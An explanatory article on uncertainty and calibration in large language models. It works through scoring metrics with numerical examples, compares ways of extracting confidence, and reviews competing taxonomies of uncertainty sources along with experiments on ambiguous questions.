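# Four sources of uncertainty in large language models, and why capability improves faster than calibration

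## Confidence, calibration and how they are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. After training on a very large collection of writing, it can answer questions, but its wrong answers are often worded as confidently as its right ones. Researchers who study uncertainty in these models try to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. They also study where the uncertainty comes from: a question can have two meanings, a step of reasoning can fail, the model may not have learned a fact, and its answer can change from one attempt to the next.

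Much of the vocabulary predates language models. Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts in a meteorology journal in 1950. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of them. The same test applies to a model that assigns its answers a 70% chance of being right.

Accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right, but a user can learn little from it about whether a particular answer is right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one attaches low confidence to its errors, a user knows which answers to check, but if the other attaches the same confidence to everything, the user can't tell which answers are likely to be wrong. They also reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5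 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figure. Finding out whether models get better at judging their answers as they get better at answering therefore depends largely on outside measurements.

### From tokens to an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the calculation runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

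p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × p(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the answer's tokens.

Suppose a model is asked who the first president of the United States was. It might give "George" 55% as the first token and then "Washington" 98%, so "George Washington" gets 0.55 × 0.98, or about 54%. It might also give 40% to starting directly with "Washington". The two answers name the same man and together get about 94%, but neither reaches 60% alone. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, gives this splitting among paraphrases as the reason for showing the model lettered options, so that each answer is a single letter that can't be paraphrased.

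A long answer can also look doubtful merely because it has more tokens. Ten tokens at 90% each, for example, multiply to 35%. The usual remedy, as Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 90% again. But the result is no longer the probability of any event. It can also be misleadingly high when the first token is the mistake, because once a model has begun a wrong name, the rest of that name is easy to predict, and those high probabilities raise the average.

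### Uncertainty belongs to a question, confidence to an answer

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, separated two quantities that people often run together. Uncertainty depends only on the question (and on the model). It measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the possible answers, commonly by the entropy

U = −Σ p(s) log p(s), summed over all possible answers s.

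Confidence depends on the question and on one particular answer, and in the simplest case it is just p(s).

The capital of France, an example from *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), shows how uncertainty differs from confidence. If a model gives Paris 95%, Lyon 3% and Toulouse 2%, the entropy is 0.33 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for an even three-way split, so uncertainty is low. A random draw will still occasionally produce "Lyon", an answer in which the model's confidence is only 3%, even though its uncertainty about the question is still 0.33 bits. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that low uncertainty occurs with low confidence more often in text generation than in ordinary classification, because a classifier normally reports its top choice and a language model often samples.

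The distinction has practical consequences, although many authors ignore it and Shorinwa and colleagues treat the two words as mostly interchangeable for simplicity. In the question-answering experiments of Lin and colleagues, confidence in a given response predicted whether that response was correct more reliably than uncertainty did. Entropy also has no natural scale on which to be calibrated, because a value of 0.33 bits is not a probability of being correct. For this reason, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an entropy measure only to rank answers and does not compute a calibration error from it.

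### Where the confidence number comes from

Token probabilities are the easiest confidence scores to obtain if the model's provider exposes them, but they are less stable than they look. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took the answers of five open models on four question sets, kept the answers fixed, and changed only the text before them. The answers' length-normalized probability averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. A token probability therefore describes an answer in a particular context and is hard to interpret without the prompt.

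Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) procedure, the model proposes an answer, then a second prompt shows that answer and asks whether it is true or false. The confidence is the probability of the token for "true". This turns an open-ended answer into a single-token choice, which avoids the paraphrase problem. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) worked better when the prompt also showed several other answers the model had sampled for the same question. Formatting still matters. For example, *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), which applies the method to models that read images, has to pool upper-case, lower-case and bracketed versions of the letters A and B before comparing them.

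Many commercial models show the user only text, so the simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask for one. Kim and Kang ask for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". According to Shorinwa and colleagues, the stated numbers lie mostly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. They also vary with wording that should not matter. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, a correct answer in its standard form received 0.114 more confidence than the same answer under an alternative name, but only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer.

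Software can estimate confidence from agreement among samples, without access to the model's internals. It asks the model the same question, say, 20 times. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) defines the confidence in an answer as the fraction of samples that match it, so 14 matches out of 20 give 70%. This method requires generating 20 answers instead of one, and a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers are the same.

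Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues trained one, called P(IK) for "I know", to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. It did well on the kind of question it was trained on but was poorly calibrated on other kinds. Probes need labelled examples and full access to the model, but they sometimes pick up information that stated confidence lacks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters in which simple probes ranked a right answer above a wrong one 60 to 80% of the time, while stated confidence on the same questions ranked them at close to chance.

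The five methods can disagree about the same answer. "The model's confidence" is shorthand for whichever of them the experimenter chose.

### One hundred answers, scored four ways

All the usual scores use only the confidence given for each answer, between 0 and 1, and whether the answer was right. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. If it gets 42 of the first group and 24 of the second right, it is right 66 times in total.

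**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|, summed over the bins,

where n is the number of answers in a bin, N the number overall, a the bin's accuracy and c its mean confidence. In the 90% bin the accuracy is 42/60, or 70%, a gap of 0.20. In the 60% bin it is 24/40, exactly 60%, and there is no gap. So ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The absolute value discards the direction of the error. Here it is overconfidence, but a model that was right 20 points more often than it claimed would score the same.

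The **root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error** squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ (n/N) × (a − c)² ).

For the 100 answers, the RMS calibration error is √(0.6 × 0.04), or 0.155. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so with the same bins the RMS error is never below the ECE. Kadavath and colleagues call it better motivated theoretically but less widely used. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions, asks for a confidence from 0 to 100% with every answer and reports the RMS error. Comparing an RMS error from one paper with an ECE from another makes the first model look worse than it is.

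The **Brier score** does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)², summed over the answers,

where c is now the confidence in a single answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The 42 right answers at 90% cost 0.01 each and the 18 wrong ones 0.81 each. At 60%, the 24 right answers cost 0.16 each and the 16 wrong ones 0.36. The total is 24.6, so the Brier score is 0.246. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25, which puts this model barely ahead of a shrug.

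*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) favours the Brier score because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. If an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model reports confidence c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which rearranges to (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on c, so the penalty is smallest only when c = p.

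**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a forbidding name and a plain meaning, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (right answers × wrong answers).

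With 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, there are 2,244 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 16 = 672 of them, and the two tie in 42 × 18 + 24 × 16 = 1,140. Each tie counts as half, so the score is (672 + 570) / 2,244, or 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The half credit is easy to overlook, and the formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only strict wins. It matters a good deal for models that state their confidence in round numbers. Without it, the same data would score 0.30.

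Suppose a second model is also right 66 times in 100 but attaches 66% confidence to every answer. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy agree, so its ECE is 0. Every pair of right and wrong answers is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its errors from its correct answers. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the degenerate case that makes ECE unsafe to report alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that a model with constant confidence q and accuracy a has an ECE of |a − q|. A change in accuracy alone can therefore change the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that has zero calibration error because it is always wrong and always reports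 0% confidence.

A third line helps in reading the other two. Suppose someone notices that the first model's "90%" really means 70% and relabels it.

| Model (66 of 100 right in each case) | ECE | RMS error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0.12 | 0.155 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| The same, with 90% relabelled as 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |
| 66% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |

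The uninformative model beats the original on the Brier score, 0.224 to 0.246, even though the score is supposed to reward telling right from wrong. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and a term usually called uncertainty, which here means only the variance of the outcomes, 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. The original model's overconfidence adds 0.024 to this (the RMS error squared), and its resolution, which comes from the small difference between its 70% group and its 60% group, subtracts 0.0024. A single Brier score doesn't show whether the problem is calibration or resolution.

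Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense find AUROC less useful for deployment, because people and programs act on the confidence numbers and AUROC doesn't measure whether those numbers match how often the answers are correct. Lin and colleagues put ranking first, because overconfidence matters only once a score orders the answers informatively, and other methods can calibrate the score afterwards. The table partly supports Lin and colleagues. Relabelling removed all of the calibration error and left AUROC unchanged, but no relabelling can make the 66% model's scores separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

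But fitting the correction requires labelled answers from the same kind of use. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another. Changing the prompt also changed how token confidence ranked the answers, raising its average AUROC from 0.57 to 0.76. Someone reading "90%" in a chat window has no correction table to apply. It is safer to draw conclusions from a report that gives both a calibration score and AUROC.

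### What bins and answer keys do to the scores

Binning can hide calibration errors because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) gives an extreme example in which 450 predictions at 52% confidence are all wrong, but the ECE is only 0.003 because underconfident predictions share their bin. A milder case is a model that gives 55% confidence to its 66 right answers and 52% to its 34 wrong ones, which separates them perfectly (an AUROC of 1). With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.12, the same as for the first model in the table. With a separate bin for each confidence value, it would be 0.47.

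Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) explains that chance gaps do not cancel because the formula takes their absolute value. Ten answers from a perfectly calibrated model at 70% confidence will show an average gap of about 11 points by chance, while a thousand answers will show a gap of about one point. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that binned ECE can be too high or too low, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. For the squared form of the error, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that the bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

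There is no agreed standard for estimating expected calibration error (ECE). Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width. At least in Kim and Kang's comparison of stated and token confidence, changing the estimation method changed ECE by at most 0.027, while changing the prompt changed it by 0.287.

Errors in an answer key bias measured calibration because they change a model's measured accuracy but not its confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) works out this effect for random label errors. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at 90% confidence, but 10% of the answers in the key are wrong and the model never gives those wrong answers. Its measured accuracy is 81%, so it appears to have a calibration error of 0.09 even though it is perfectly calibrated. An equally accurate model that reported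 81% confidence would be underconfident but appear perfectly calibrated. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that adding test questions generally does not remove this bias, and that a majority vote among fallible annotators need not remove it either. The paper's correction uses estimates of how often each annotator errs in each direction.

Hard benchmarks are the most exposed to errors in the answer key, since few people can check it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 for faults in the question, answer or worked solution, and left 689 as undecided. Eight leading models were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate on average on the audited version. If an overconfident model's stated confidences stayed the same, its measured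 calibration gap would shrink by about as much.

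## The four sources of uncertainty and rival divisions

Neither calibration error nor AUROC shows why a model was unsure of an answer. The reason matters because different causes need different remedies. A user can clarify an ambiguous question by adding a detail, but rewording a question won't supply a fact the model never learned.

Statisticians and engineers traditionally sort uncertainty into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data, and further training can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two questions. A model that is unsure of the answer to "What is 2+3?" lacks knowledge of arithmetic. But even a perfectly informed model would be unsure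 how to answer "Who is the president of this country?" because the question doesn't say which country.

### Input, reasoning, parameters and prediction

In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues find these two types insufficient for language models, whose answers also vary with the input and with how software picks tokens. They keep the classical types but also divide uncertainty by its source.

Input uncertainty arises when a prompt is ambiguous or incomplete. The survey's examples are "What is the capital of this country?", which leaves out the country, and "Summarize this document", which leaves out how much detail the reader wants. Liu and colleagues class this uncertainty as aleatoric because even a perfect model can't determine what the user meant. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter uncertainty comes from gaps in training, where a fact was missing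 from the data or the model learned a wrong version of it. It is epistemic because better data can fill the gaps.

They class the other two, reasoning and prediction uncertainty, as mixtures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Reasoning uncertainty arises when a model works through several steps or retrieves documents, and uncertainty at any step can make the result unreliable. It is aleatoric if the problem is ambiguous and epistemic if the model reasons badly. Prediction uncertainty is variation among a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. For example, a model may give different answers about the side effects of a new experimental drug both because several answers are plausible and because it has seen no reliable data.

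A single question can involve all four sources. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, for the actor Walter Matthau's first film. It consistently answered *The Gangster*, but the right answer is *The Kentuckian*, from 1955. Suppose someone instead asks how old Matthau was when his first film came out. "First film" could mean his first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen, which is input uncertainty. The model may have the wrong film in its weights, as Gemma did. Even with the right film, it can make a reasoning error. Subtracting his birth year, 1920, from 1955 gives 35, but the film came out before his October birthday, so he was 34. Finally, the model's answer can vary between attempts. In 20 attempts, it might say 34 eleven times, 35 seven times and something else twice. Those counts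 show that the model is unsure, but not which of the other three problems caused this.

Most research measures that last kind of variation. Of the 35 rows in the survey's table of methods, 21 concern prediction uncertainty alone, three combine it with parameter uncertainty, five concern reasoning, three concern parameters alone, and three concern the input. Liu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to prediction uncertainty being the easiest to estimate. When a paper reports a model's "uncertainty" without qualification, the term therefore usually refers to the spread of the model's answers or token probabilities, whatever caused it.

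### Splitting the total

Researchers isolate one source of uncertainty by varying one thing and holding the rest fixed. They might clarify a question in several ways, or put the same question to several separately trained copies of a model. If the answers differ between versions of the question or model, whatever the researchers varied is a source of uncertainty. Any spread within a single version has some other cause.

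Entropy makes this exact. Let each version v have a weight w(v), with the weights adding up to 1, and let p(s | v) be the probability of answer s under that version. The average probability of the answer is p(s) = Σ w(v) p(s | v). For every answer and version, it is true by simple rearrangement that

−log p(s) = −log p(s | v) + log[ p(s | v) / p(s) ].

Now multiply both sides by w(v) p(s | v) and add up over all the versions and answers. On the left, the weighted probabilities of each answer add up to p(s), which leaves the entropy of the averaged answers:

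−Σ p(s) log p(s) = Σ w(v) × [ −Σ p(s | v) log p(s | v) ] + Σ w(v) × Σ p(s | v) log[ p(s | v) / p(s) ].

The total uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual versions plus the disagreement between them. This disagreement, which information theorists call mutual information, is never negative, and it is zero only when all the versions give the same probabilities.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of "this country" and is equally likely to mean France or Australia. The model assigns 100% to Paris if the country is France, and 50% each to Canberra and Sydney if it is Australia. Averaged over the two readings, Paris gets 50% and the two Australian cities get 25% each, for a total entropy of 1.5 bits. The entropy is 0 bits within the French reading and 1 bit within the Australian one, an average of 0.5 bits. The remaining 1 bit comes from the disagreement between the answers under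 the two readings. Naming the country would remove that 1 bit on average, and teaching the model Australia's capital would remove the other 0.5 bits.

The arithmetic is the same whatever v stands for, but the choice of v determines which term is labeled epistemic and which aleatoric. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) varies the weights of a neural network, so disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty and the entropy within each version measures aleatoric uncertainty. Hou and colleagues vary the clarifications, as in the example, which swaps the labels. Disagreement then measures ambiguity, an aleatoric source, and the remaining entropy is taken to represent missing knowledge. They caution that this reading of the remaining entropy assumes ambiguity is the only aleatoric source and departs from the usual definition of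 epistemic uncertainty.

Varying the weights of a large language model is difficult because a company normally deploys one trained copy, so there is no disagreement between copies to measure. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that the formula then counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model lacks the fact. In the example, the model's uncertainty about Canberra would look irreducible. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) adds that the disagreement term has no tractable estimator for models of this size, so researchers have to use approximations.

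Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, raise the more basic objection that researchers don't agree on what the classical terms mean. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin always lands heads or always lands tails, but doesn't know which. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum by the formula above, because the two remaining hypotheses make opposite predictions. A rival school counts the hypotheses and calls the uncertainty close to minimal, because only two remain. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of several kinds of machine-learning model in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they carried almost the same information.

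They also argue that whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the system can do. A model that must answer at once cannot obtain a missing country name, but a chatbot can ask for it. Liu and colleagues' classification of input uncertainty as aleatoric therefore fits a single exchange better than a conversation.

### Do the four sources overlap?

Prediction uncertainty does not seem to belong in the list of four, because the other three can cause it. An ambiguous prompt, a gap in knowledge or an unreliable reasoning step can each make the answer change between samples, so adding the four together would count the same uncertainty more than once.

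Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, build their list from the mechanics of generation instead. The prompt and the weights determine the token probabilities, and a decoding procedure turns those probabilities into text:

text = decode(T), where T = P(prompt, weights).

Each part of the formula corresponds to one source of uncertainty: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and decoding. Ou and colleagues treat uncertainty in reasoning as a consequence of these four rather than a fifth source, and say it accumulates as the model writes each step.

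This division separates two things that "prediction uncertainty" combines. For example, Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma who voiced Gomez in a cartoon of *The Addams Family*. It correctly named John Astin when the software always took the most probable token, but random sampling sometimes produced Ted Cassidy. Sampling introduced this error, and an operator could prevent it by changing a setting.

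But token probabilities are not an independent source either, because the prompt and weights fully determine them under Ou and colleagues' own formula. It seems better to treat them as a place where uncertainty from other sources can be measured. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) draws roughly this distinction between the source of uncertainty and the point in the computation where a researcher measures it. The paper illustrates it with a mathematics question to a small Qwen model, whose sampled answers agreed on a wrong result while its internal state showed signs of uncertainty.

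The two lists also lead to different classifications of the same methods. Liu and colleagues put P(True), which has a model judge whether its own answer is true, under prediction uncertainty. Ou and colleagues assign it no source because its score comes from the model's self-assessment. Although they call reasoning uncertainty a consequence, their table gives "reasoning" as the source for several methods.

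A bigger problem with relying on samples is that they don't always reflect the underlying uncertainty. Gemma consistently answered *The Gangster* despite a gap in its knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found a similar problem with ambiguity. Its dataset has 539 questions in three versions, one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that lacks a necessary detail. The experiment applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models. When a detail was missing, the models almost never produced a clarifying question. They consistently answered according to one interpretation, so their measured uncertainty was lower than on questions they simply got wrong.

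Questions with several acceptable answers had the opposite effect. A model that knows both main factions in the English Civil War may split its probability evenly when asked to name one, so it scores as uncertain even though it knows both answers. In this experiment, unpredictable answers came more from clear questions with several right answers than from ambiguous ones, although Liu and colleagues expect ambiguous prompts to produce unpredictable outputs.

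### Three sources put to the test

Taparia and colleagues leave out reasoning and divide uncertainty into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness. For each, they collected five answers while varying one thing: the wording of the question, the weights (through five lightly retrained copies of the model), or the random draw. They grouped answers with the same meaning, computed the entropy over the groups, and checked whether high entropy predicted a wrong answer. The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores are AUROC, so 0.5 is chance:

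| Questions and model | Varying the wording | Varying the weights | Varying the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Trivia, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On trivia, the uncertainty scores for wording and for the random draw both helped predict failures. The failure rate was 17% when both scores were low and 83% when both were high. The best predictor differed between the models, and Taparia and colleagues conclude that the dominant source of uncertainty depends on the model and the task.

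The labels may be misleading, though. Varying the weights predicted nothing on trivia, which is largely a test of knowledge, so knowledge gaps very likely mattered there. The five copies probably shared most of their gaps, since they came from the same base model and differed only in a brief round of extra training.

The "input ambiguity" score has a different problem, which is that it can be high for a clear question. One of the paper's examples asks which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on 10 December 1993. The question is very specific, yet it scores 0.72 because the model's answer changed with the phrasing. Rewording a question without changing its meaning leaves any ambiguity in place, so the score measures sensitivity to phrasing, which can come from weak knowledge. Hou and colleagues' clarifications test ambiguity better because each one selects a different meaning.

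On mathematics, no score reached 0.6, and two of Gemma's fell well below chance, meaning that its answers varied more on problems it got right than on those it got wrong. Taparia and colleagues suggest that the models confidently followed wrong lines of reasoning. If so, their three components miss the main cause of failure, which supports keeping reasoning as a category even if it results from other sources. But the evidence is thin. The paper describes two different rules for marking answers, one based on overlapping words and the other on whether two answers imply each other, and neither suits numerical answers particularly well.

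Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that their components overlap and don't add up to a total. They offer the division as a diagnostic tool, and it is practical for someone running a chatbot, who can respond by asking the user to clarify, looking the fact up, or changing how the software samples. Ou and colleagues' version is more helpful for choosing a measurement method, since their table also records which methods need access to the model's internals and which need extra training. Developers may prefer the scheme in *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which follows a model from data collection to use and so points to the stage that needs work.

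For agents, which act over many steps and use other software, Lin, Lan and colleagues add three sources to the classical two: unreliable tools, errors that accumulate, and mistaken claims from other agents. Their remedies include repeating a query, undoing earlier steps and keeping dissenting views. Liu and colleagues' four sources are less tidy than some of these schemes, but they treat reasoning as a separate source, and the mathematics results suggest that a scheme is worse without it.

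The division also affects how to interpret progress. Ou and colleagues found that larger models had lower uncertainty estimates under every method they tested on open models. Some of that decline is justified, because larger models tend to know more. But a question that omits the country is just as ambiguous for a large model as for a small one, so a lower estimate on that question would be a sign of overconfidence.

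## Input uncertainty: questions with more than one meaning

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two right answers because there are two well-known films. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) uses this question as its main example of an ambiguous input. Even a model that knows both films can't tell which one the user means unless the user adds the year.

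### Clarify, answer, compare

Hou and colleagues' method, input clarification ensembling, estimates how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the question. It needs only the model's text output. A language model writes several clarifications, such as "the film is the 1967 cartoon", and software adds each one to the original question. The model under test then answers each clarified version repeatedly. Hou and colleagues drew ten answers per version, grouped those with the same meaning, and used each group's share as its probability. The entropy formula from the previous section then splits the total uncertainty into disagreement between the answers to different versions and uncertainty within each version.

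Suppose the two films are equally likely and the model is sure of the answer for each. Averaged over the two versions, each actor gets 50%, so the total entropy is

−(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, or about 0.69.

The entropy of 0.69 is calculated with natural logarithms and equals 1 bit. Within each version, one answer has a probability of 100%, so the entropy is zero. The whole 0.69 therefore comes from disagreement between the versions, which is input uncertainty.

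Now suppose the user did name the 2016 film, but the model splits its probability evenly between Johansson and another actress. The total uncertainty is again 0.69. Clarifying the question doesn't change the split, so disagreement between the versions is zero and all the uncertainty is within them.

The result depends on good clarifications. Tang and colleagues require each clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" is clear but fails because it asks about a different character. They also treat clarifications with the same answer as one. Without that rule, a list with nine descriptions of the 1967 film and one of the 2016 film would give Holloway a 90% probability, and the measured ambiguity would fall from 0.69 to 0.33.

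### Spotting ambiguous questions and instructions

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions sampled from AmbigQA, a dataset of search questions that annotators marked as ambiguous or clear. Each ambiguous question comes with a rewritten version for each of its readings. One entry is a question about the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country. The researchers also used ChatGPT to build a second dataset, AmbigInst, of instructions that a reader could follow in more than one way, each paired with about 15 clear questions.

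The model under test was GPT-3.5 Turbo. AUROC here is the chance that an ambiguous item gets a higher score than a clear one:

| Score used to detect ambiguity | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers to the original question | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| The model's own stated estimate of ambiguity | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Disagreement when the worked examples in the prompt change | 0.536 | – |
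| Disagreement between generated clarifications | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Disagreement between the dataset's own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Plain entropy was barely better than chance on the search questions. Clarifications helped considerably, and writing them seems to be the hard part, judging by the last row. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA are apparent only to someone who has read the relevant Wikipedia pages, whereas Hou and colleagues deliberately made those in AmbigInst explicit, so 0.717 is probably the better guide to ordinary use. The last row is an upper bound, not a usable method, because AmbigQA supplies alternative readings only for questions its annotators had already found ambiguous.

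A single question's score is also hard to interpret. A clear question should have no disagreement between its clarifications, but when GPT-4 wrote them, the clear questions in AmbigQA averaged 0.28, compared with 0.67 for the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 may have invented distinctions that don't matter. Ten answers are also a small sample, and chance differences between the versions can only raise the estimate.

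Two further checks gave the expected results. When Hou and colleagues clarified the questions and reran the whole procedure on them, the measured ambiguity dropped sharply. They also chose one of the valid answers as the one a user wanted, and found that offering more clarifications made it more likely that one of them led to that answer. This gain was smaller on AmbigQA than on AmbigInst, but it means a chatbot could let users choose from a list of clarifications.

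### Rewording a question tests something else

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, also vary the prompt, but they try to keep its meaning the same. Their method, sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification, paraphrases the question, adds harmless characters such as extra question marks, or changes the general instructions that come before it. It can also change the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. The confidence in the original answer y₀ is its average similarity to the answers yᵢ from the k altered prompts:

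confidence = Σ wᵢ × similarity(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, summed over i = 1 to k,

where the weight wᵢ is larger for prompts that stay closer to the original.

One of their examples is "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" Jay-Z is more than 17 years older, so the answer is yes, but GPT-3 answered no with a likelihood of 92%. Asking again in the same words would usually have produced the same mistake. Across four paraphrases, the model answered yes twice and no twice, so its confidence in "no" fell to 50%.

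In tests of five models on four question sets, the method cut expected calibration error by about half on average compared with older methods, and five altered prompts produced most of the gain. Some of the improvement came from raising the temperature, which makes answers disagree more on every question. This lowers an overconfident model's average confidence whether or not the model separates right answers from wrong ones. But Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the correlation between confidence and accuracy, so the method probably does more than lower every confidence score.

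The Jay-Z question has one answer, however anyone words it. If the model's answer changes with the wording, that is a flaw a better model would not have. But the *Jungle Book* question would still have two answers even if the model were perfect, and a better model should often be *more* divided on such questions. Tang and colleagues found that larger models had generally learned more of the valid answers to AmbigQA questions, so they had more answers to be uncertain between.

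Paraphrasing a question doesn't remove its ambiguity, so a model that always assumes the question is about the 2016 film will name Johansson each time, and its agreement score will be close to 100%.

Researchers often group ambiguity with sensitivity to wording. Ou and colleagues use "input uncertainty" to cover both, and their table lists the same sources of uncertainty for SPUQ and clarification ensembling. Hou and colleagues switched to rephrased questions when they tested whether total uncertainty predicts mistakes. On 200 search questions, total uncertainty predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.638 for the entropy of answers to the original wording. The method is therefore useful for catching errors, but this result isn't evidence that it detects ambiguity.

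### When a spread of answers is correct

A model that can name both main factions in the English Civil War can still look uncertain when asked to name one. Its answers split between the two names, as they would if only one were right and the model lacked the information to pick it.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved that this problem has no solution for any method that looks only at the spread of answers. They define the model's error as the distance between the true probabilities of the answers, p\*, and the model's probabilities, p:

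error = Σ p\*(s) log[ p\*(s) / p(s) ], summed over the answers s.

When a question has one right answer, this error reduces to −log p(right answer). A model split evenly between two names then has an error of at least 0.69, and the minimum rises if it is split evenly among more names. High entropy therefore guarantees a large error. A model with low entropy can still be confidently wrong, but this can't happen very often if its average error is low. This is why entropy predicts error fairly well on ordinary trivia.

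The guarantee disappears once several answers may be right. For any probabilities p that a model assigns to K answers, the true probabilities might match p, and then the error is zero. But the only right answer might instead be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the error is at least log K. Because p is the same in both cases, no formula that uses only p can distinguish them.

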